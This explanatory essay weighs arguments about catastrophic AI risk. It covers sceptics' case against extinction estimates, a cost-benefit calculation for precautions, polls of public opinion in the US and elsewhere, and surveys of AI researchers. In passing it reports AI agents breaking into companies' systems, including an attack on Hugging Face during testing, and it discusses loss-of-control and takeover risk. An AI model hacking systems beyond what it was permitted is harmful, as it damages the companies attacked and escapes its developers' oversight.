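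A milder form of the argument from history says that society can adapt to new technology because it spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this argument and compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with a new language model, a legal research tool that uses it, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford replies in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that such comparisons give a false sense of security because AI differs from earlier technologies in speed and scale.

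The argument from slow diffusion is weaker for risks that don't depend on widespread adoption. Slow diffusion delays a law firm's use of AI, but a criminal doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for a committee to approve the software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before diffusion had begun. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had not paid enough attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model.

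### Whose predictions have failed?

AI executives have a poor record of predicting when things will happen. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later his company claimed only that AI wrote the large majority of the company's own code, which is impressive but falls short of his prediction.

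Amodei also warned in May 2025 of heavy white-collar job losses. A year later Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, thought this unlikely and noted that US unemployment was still below 5%. Amodei's forecast covered one to five years, so it hasn't failed yet.

Sceptics have done no better when they have said what AI can't do. In January 2022 LeCun said that a language model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a future "GPT-5000". Chatbots could answer such questions little more than a year later. The Brookings commentator's doubts about AI agents doing AI research have aged badly too. Narayanan and Kapoor say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to them, adds that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already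 false or soon will be. (The "soon will be" is itself a prediction.)

These are famous misses rather than a fair sample, so they can't show which side forecasts better. They do suggest that executives are too optimistic about how soon AI will change the wider world, and that sceptics are too sure of what the next model won't be able to do. None of these forecasts was about a catastrophe, so they are mostly evidence about timing.

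If the predicted dates keep slipping, the case for postponing work on the problem is stronger, but only if enough time remains to solve it. Yampolskiy points out that safety methods could take even longer to develop than superintelligence. Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that a closer comparison would be planning to move everyone there without considering what they would breathe.

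### "Nobody knows the probability"

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor made the most careful case against using estimates of extinction risk, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to basing public policy on these particular forecasts, not to forecasting in general.

Car insurers estimate the chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support that kind of estimate. Scientists can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact, which also has no recent precedent, because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38%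 among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

We can't use track records to decide whose judgement of the risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. Someone can therefore predict elections very well and still vastly overestimate the chance of rare disasters.

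They suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. They accept that the numbers could also be too low for other reasons, but set those reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to prove their case. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't impose burdensome limits because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend rejecting restrictions on AI development and choosing policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

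Aryeh Englander gave the best short reply in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had also claimed that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Englander agreed that policies should make sense if the danger is small, and asked why they shouldn't also have to make sense if it is large. The point about freedom has a similar problem, because letting development continue exposes people to a danger that many of them have not accepted.

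Governments that refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe still have to decide whether to take precautions, and that decision depends on the probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costing 1 unit would reduce its probability by a fifth. If the probability without the precaution is p, the precaution saves 1,000 × 0.2 × p = 200p units on average, which is more than it costs if p is above 0.5%.

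Published estimates, including the tournament's medians, fall on both sides of that line. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a probability of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but stressed that the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Amodei's lowest figure is 10%.

| Estimate | Probability | Average saving | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced forecasters | 0.38% | 0.76 | No |
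| Bates | 1.6% | 3.2 | Yes |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 6 | Yes |
| Amodei | 10% | 20 | Yes |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing (the tournament asked about extinction, while Amodei's figure is for a loosely defined outcome), and the three-to-one split between the rows doesn't settle the question. But an official who rejects this precaution because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as someone who thinks it is below 0.5%. Suppose the official can't decide between 0.1% and 3% and considers them equally likely. The average is 1.55%, so the precaution is still worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask what justifies treating the two figures as equally likely.

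The other numbers in the example matter just as much. If the precaution cost only 0.1, it would be worth taking above 0.05%, and every estimate in the table would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind. If the precaution removed only a fiftieth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 5%, and only Amodei's figure would be high enough. If it increased the risk, as they think restrictions on development would, no probability could justify it, and a higher probability would strengthen the case against it. People who agree on how likely a catastrophe is can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a moratorium.

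A large enough loss can also justify precautions against a very unlikely catastrophe. At a loss of 1,000,000 the line falls to 0.0005%, and if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly cost. They are right that a government can't be run on that principle, since it would justify any precaution against any imaginable extinction. But the calculation above used a finite loss, so the decision still depended on the probability.

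Their position has since become more practical. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified but say it needs a stronger case than a response to proven harm. They want a stronger case still if the burden falls on companies that didn't cause the harm, or if the government acts by emergency decree. They would rather build up society's defences than try to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands, because they think AI has no bottleneck like the hard-to-get enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, and that rival states can match the best models within months.

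By September they were calling for urgent action against cyberattacks by AI agents. They based this on evidence about that specific danger, without estimating the chance of extinction. This approach works well for dangers that appear early, but less well for any that would first appear at full scale. The disagreement they started with is about whether AI poses any dangers of that second kind.

### How to tell reasoned doubt from evasion

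Someone who avoids the question may still be right, so these checks are better for judging the quality of an argument than for estimating the size of the risk.

- **Ask what would change their mind.** Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of what they had got wrong after the incidents of 2026. People who say there is no evidence should be able to describe what evidence would look like, and should not change the description when it turns up.
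- **Check which warning they are answering.** It is easy to make fun of conscious robots that hate people. That does nothing to answer a warning about an engineered pandemic, or about a system that does what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted.
- **Look for one standard of proof.** A person who rejects a 3% chance of extinction as guesswork shouldn't be certain that regulation would let China win, or that AI will cure cancer.
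- **See what they do instead.** If bias and fraud matter more, they should be supporting measures against bias and fraud. If it is too early to act on superintelligence, they should be able to say what they are waiting for.

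## Has the public become more worried?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2023. General worry has changed little since then, even though the warnings have become louder. The clearest recent increases are in fear of job losses, opposition to data centres, and worry among young people and liberals.

The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who repeat their own questions, but Our World in Data points out that long-run data of this kind is rare for AI. Comparing polls from different companies can mislead. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the September poll that AP reported, the figure was 64%. The gap is more likely to come from differences in how the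 pollsters worded the question or whom they reached than from Americans calming down over a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

### The same question, asked again

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan US research organisation, has the most regular survey series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It published a first result in April 2023, MarketingProfs reports the one from December 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more. Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 question about AI and human existence. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly question about whether AI does more harm than good.

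Other comparisons cover a much shorter period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two rounds of interviews with largely the same people, held within a few months. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives their September result. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a later Reuters/Ipsos poll that included a question about the future of humankind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about harm in people's daily lives.

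| Pollster | What people said | Results | Latest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | 3,488 adults |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 1,112 adult citizens |
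| Monmouth University | At least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence | 44% (2015), 55% (Jan 2023) | 805 adults |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | US adults |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) | 1,320 adults |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (Aug 2026), 39% (Sept 2026) | 1,277 adults |
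| Reuters/Ipsos | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% (Oct 2026), roughly the same in Aug 2025 | 3,526 voters |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% (Sept 2026), little different in Mar 2026 | US adults |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. Pew had simplified its question after 2021, but the first result with the new wording was only one point higher than the 2021 result, so the wording doesn't explain the rise. Monmouth had already found part of the change by January 2023, when fear for human existence was 11 points higher than in 2015, though views of AI's effect on jobs and the quality of life were about the same.

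Pessimism about AI in general is much older. In 1987, 39% of Americans told the pollster Cambridge Reports that AI would do more harm than good, according to Monmouth University. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, the figure was 41%, according to a list of surveys kept by the research group AI Impacts. The share who expected more good than harm changed more, falling from 20% to 9%.

The latest figures from Pew, YouGov and Gallup are no higher than their 2023 figures, but the three long-running series disagree about what happened in between. Pew's figure hardly moved, while YouGov's fell by ten points and then recovered seven, and Gallup's fell by nine and recovered eight. These falls are too large to be due to chance. Pew may have missed the dip because it asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and someone who stops worrying about extinction can still be more concerned than excited about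 AI at work or at school. YouGov's 2023 figure may also be slightly high because its extinction question followed two others that could have affected the answers.

The results from 2026 also seem to conflict. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September. But the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point rise. The two pollsters also asked about different things. In October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society but only 49% said it was bad for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). So people could become more pessimistic about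 AI's effect on society without changing their minds about its effect on their own lives.

The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind is more informative, because the two polls were 14 months apart and the later one was large. Between the polls, AI agents hacked into companies and several of the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, yet the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control and put humanity at risk stayed about the same. Many of them had evidently reached that view before the events of 2026. Some may hold it more strongly now, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure that.

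Of the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring, so a different mix of respondents can't explain changes in the results. Respondents' expectations for AI's impact on the country barely changed. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, so opinions about AI can move quickly when the question is about something local. The summer survey ended just before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so these figures don't reflect any reaction to that.

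### Jobs and young people

The pollsters agree that people have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, though they don't agree about attitudes to AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded the steepest rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

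The flat line in Pew's main series also hides a large change between age groups.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, and these changes roughly cancel out in the national figure. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Annenberg's under-30s became slightly less negative between spring and summer, but there were only about 220 of them, so this is weak evidence against a trend found in two larger surveys.

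This new worry among young people isn't necessarily about catastrophe. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and it reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to reduce creativity and human connection.

### How many people expect a catastrophe?

By the autumn of 2026, polls had found that either three quarters or one third of Americans feared for human survival, depending on how the question was asked. The higher figure came from a poll by Politico and the London firm Public First, which offered people several levels of risk to choose from (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The lower figure came from a poll by the US magazine The Argument, which asked in early summer whether extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

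| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, released 30 September |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico/Public First, 13–15 September |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October |
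| Very concerned about human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac |
| A significant risk of destruction, or almost certain | 37% | Politico/Public First |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, published 21 October |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters | The Argument, 29 May–3 June |
| Destruction is almost certain | 17% | Politico/Public First |

These answers are more consistent than they look. Most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity, or say that the idea worries them, and a little over a third think the risk is serious. The smaller figure is a better measure of how many people are alarmed, because even a slight worry can make someone "somewhat concerned". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median American answer in Coleman and colleagues' research, can honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and tell The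 Argument that extinction is unlikely.

Mentioning AI may also affect the answer. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is slightly fewer than the 43% who were concerned about AI the previous June, even though "a technology" includes AI. The gap is small and the polls were nine months apart, but the result fits the earlier finding that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can picture it, since "a technology" is hard to picture.

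Poll results on AI's general effect depend heavily on whether people can choose a middle option. ABC News and its partners reported only "good" and "bad" for society, and 57% chose bad. In Gallup's poll, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 39% said it does more harm. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% were also negative, but half of the respondents were unsure or didn't answer. A campaigner could therefore quote 57% and a company 39%, even though public opinion may have been much the same in these polls.

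### Should companies slow down or stop?

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published on 18 September, also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

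Politico's poll seems to show much more support for stopping, but it didn't offer slowing down as an option. In that poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Respondents could otherwise only say they didn't know, so many who wanted companies to go more slowly probably chose the pause. When Reuters/Ipsos asked only about slowing down, 55% called it a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

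Answers also depend on what the question asks about. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey used the usual definition of superintelligence, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. This result doesn't conflict with Quinnipiac's 30%, because a person can oppose building superintelligence and still want better chatbots.

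Safety requirements are more popular than any of these measures. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI down. Most respondents would not notice such a slowdown, and support might fall if the question mentioned a drawback they would notice, such as higher prices or a lost job.

### People who misuse AI, or AI that acts on its own

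Most of the industry's recent warnings have been about losing control of AI, but Americans worry more about what other people will do with it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The results are compatible because Quinnipiac made people choose the bigger worry, while CBS let them report both.

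Misuse and loss of control could both be catastrophic, so a politician who wants public support for precautions could start with misuse. But measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, don't necessarily help with a system that escapes its developer's control.

Most people have not dismissed the warnings as advertising either. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in those leaders. People can reasonably believe that AI leaders are sincere about the danger and still not trust them to handle it.

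### Democrats and Republicans

Pew's analysis, reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), shows that from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. The gap closed in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way.

Since then, most measures show Democrats more worried, particularly about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates have become much less worried, the national figure is probably now above its 2023 level, which would make YouGov's question an exception to the mostly flat trend in the other series.

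In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC News and its partners that there was a high risk of extinction. The two sides agree more on the most extreme answer. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by 2024 vote. In that poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose the next level down, a "significant" risk.

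Republican voters are also less opposed to action than Trump's statements might suggest. Trump voters narrowly preferred a pause to continued development, by 44% to 40%, while Harris voters preferred it by 58% to 28%. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation of AI. A third of Republicans said the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all. Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% between spring and summer, though a change of that size within one party could be due to chance.

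### Worried, but voting on other things

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters gives the clearest measure of how high AI ranks among voters' concerns. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

About 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and put AI in their top two priorities, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were almost no more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

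Some of these voters may not have meant their answer literally, or may have had a distant future in mind. Others may have seen no difference between the parties on AI, which would be a good reason to vote on other issues. The poll also came before the summer's hacking incidents and resignations, so AI may have mattered more to voters by the November midterms.

Surveys that supply a list of fears give a very different impression. In April 2026, Chapman University in California asked 1,221 Americans how much they feared various things, and included questions about AI for the first time. AI harming politics came third, feared by 51.9%, after corrupt officials and a new world war, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. In October, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was a threat to American workers, and 60% said the same of illegal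 immigration. Voters didn't have to choose between the two, so the poll doesn't show that AI would win a candidate more votes than immigration.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI in daily life than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

But Americans are not unusually keen on a pause. Politico's September survey covered 12,407 people in six countries, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the US and 45.1% for Germany. The article describes these as the shares who see a risk in uncontrolled AI, but they almost certainly show support for a pause, because the American figure matches the 48% who wanted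 one and not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. If so, British and American opinion is about the same, even though most of the companies that would have to pause are American.

In an online survey of 1,800 Russians from 3 to 6 November 2026, 59% thought fears that humans could lose control of AI were justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Russians under 30 were the least worried, with 49% thinking the fears were justified, compared with 68% of those aged 60 and over. In 2021, young Americans were also much less worried than the oldest Americans, but that gap has nearly closed.

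Chinese opinion of AI products looks much more favourable than American opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The true gap may be smaller, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People who like AI products may also still worry about catastrophe. In Coleman and colleagues' research, the median Chinese estimate of the chance of human extinction, from any cause, was three times the American one. The Ipsos question was about products and services, so it gives American officials little reason to assume that the Chinese public would oppose limits on dangerous AI.

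## How have the views of experts and officials changed?

AI researchers expect powerful AI much sooner than they did ten years ago, but they think it is only slightly more likely to end in disaster. Governments' public statements have changed far more. In November 2023, the US joined 27 other countries in warning of "catastrophic" harm from AI. Less than three years later, the US president called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax.

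### The same survey, four times

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences almost the same questions. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers therefore predate the break-ins and resignations of 2026. Most of the older figures in the table come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

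| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (median) | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Same question (mean) | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
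| Want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 48% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The median estimate of extinction risk doubled between the last two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. A fairly small change of opinion was enough to double the median, because people tend to guess probabilities in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents said 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question, and in 2024 the figure was 51% across all wordings.

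The wording of a question can change the answers more than a year does. In 2023, half of the researchers answered the question in the table, and a quarter answered a narrower one about extinction that happens because humans can't control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the narrower question had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the question in the table, and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. The gap between the two means is bigger than the rise from 2023 to 2024.

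AI Impacts also asks researchers how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines outperformed people at everything. The median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean estimate fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so on this question researchers became, if anything, less pessimistic in the year of the pause letter.

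The change in expected dates is easier to trust. In 2016 researchers thought AI would need 45 years to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. By the end of 2024 they thought it would need 18, which puts the date at 2042. The dates themselves depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question in 2024, about when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. That date has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 one, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

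### Could worried people be skewing the results?

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to an earlier round because he thought the questions were written from a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

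AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey against the charge that worried people dominated it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure. This is a good answer to the charge, though AI Impacts is defending its own work. It doesn't rule out smaller biases, and the response rate has since dropped by a third.

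Portfolio notes a possible bias in the opposite direction. Frontier developers publish less at these conferences than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

In the 2024 survey, about 760 researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster a chance of at least 10%. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously, even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the chance was zero.

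### A 10% risk that few people name first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. One of the team's own articles, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers in its subtitle that "our survey suggests not".

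That subtitle goes too far, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name disinformation first, since it is already happening. AI Impacts found the same order of priorities in 2024, when 83% of the researchers it surveyed thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The London survey was done in the summer of 2024, a few months before the AI Impacts one, so a change of mood is unlikely to explain the difference. AI Impacts, which has an interest in pointing out the London survey's weaknesses, reports that its response rate was 4%.

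Researchers who accept the risk also disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. In 2023, 38% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. A year later, each option had 34%, and the share who chose much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

The only survey here from after the summer of 2026 covered just 103 researchers. The news site Cybernews ran it in October, and nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The margin of error for such a small sample is about ten percentage points, so opinion could easily be unchanged from what AI Impacts found in 2024.

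Experts may disagree about catastrophic risk partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Reading about these ideas may make people more worried, although those who are already worried are also more likely to seek them out.

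### What risk specialists think

The most alarming expert figures come from a different group. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 people from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The experts rated 24 risks. If things continue as they are, they thought, 18 of these each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With reasonable, affordable precautions, the number fell to five:

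- dangerous capabilities in the AI systems themselves
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power.

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so much of what the experts had in mind may fall well short of mass death, which would explain why unemployment is on the list.

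MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also cautions against combining the 18 figures into one. Treating them as independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the categories overlap, and a single cyberattack could count under several. The participants specialise in assessing AI risk, so they know more about it than the average conference author, but they also probably chose the field because they were worried. The study covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether such specialists have become more alarmed.

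### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about where AI was leading.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that many copies of the same model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which human brains can't do. Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After ChatGPT, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He later wrote about how hard researchers find it to accept that their own life's work could be dangerous.

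Both men had mainly changed their estimate of the timing, as the surveyed researchers did that year. Their warnings deserve some extra weight because they cast doubt on the work that made the two men famous. LeCun saw the same chatbots but kept his doubts about language models. The new evidence persuaded only people who already thought this approach might work.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, shows the same pattern. He was never a sceptic, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

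Striking statements by individuals are a poor guide to what most experts think. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier developers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

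### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first jointly warned of catastrophic harm from AI in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park. The US, China and the European Union all signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and the governments commissioned an international scientific report, which Bengio led.

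The later summits had other priorities, and their names reflect this. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the motto of people, planet and progress. (Dean Ball's report of officials dismissing artificial general intelligence came from this summit.)

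Days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Many people took this as a retreat, but the institute had dropped some present harms and kept the catastrophic ones. That summer it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The US institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but it too kept testing models for biological and cyber risks.

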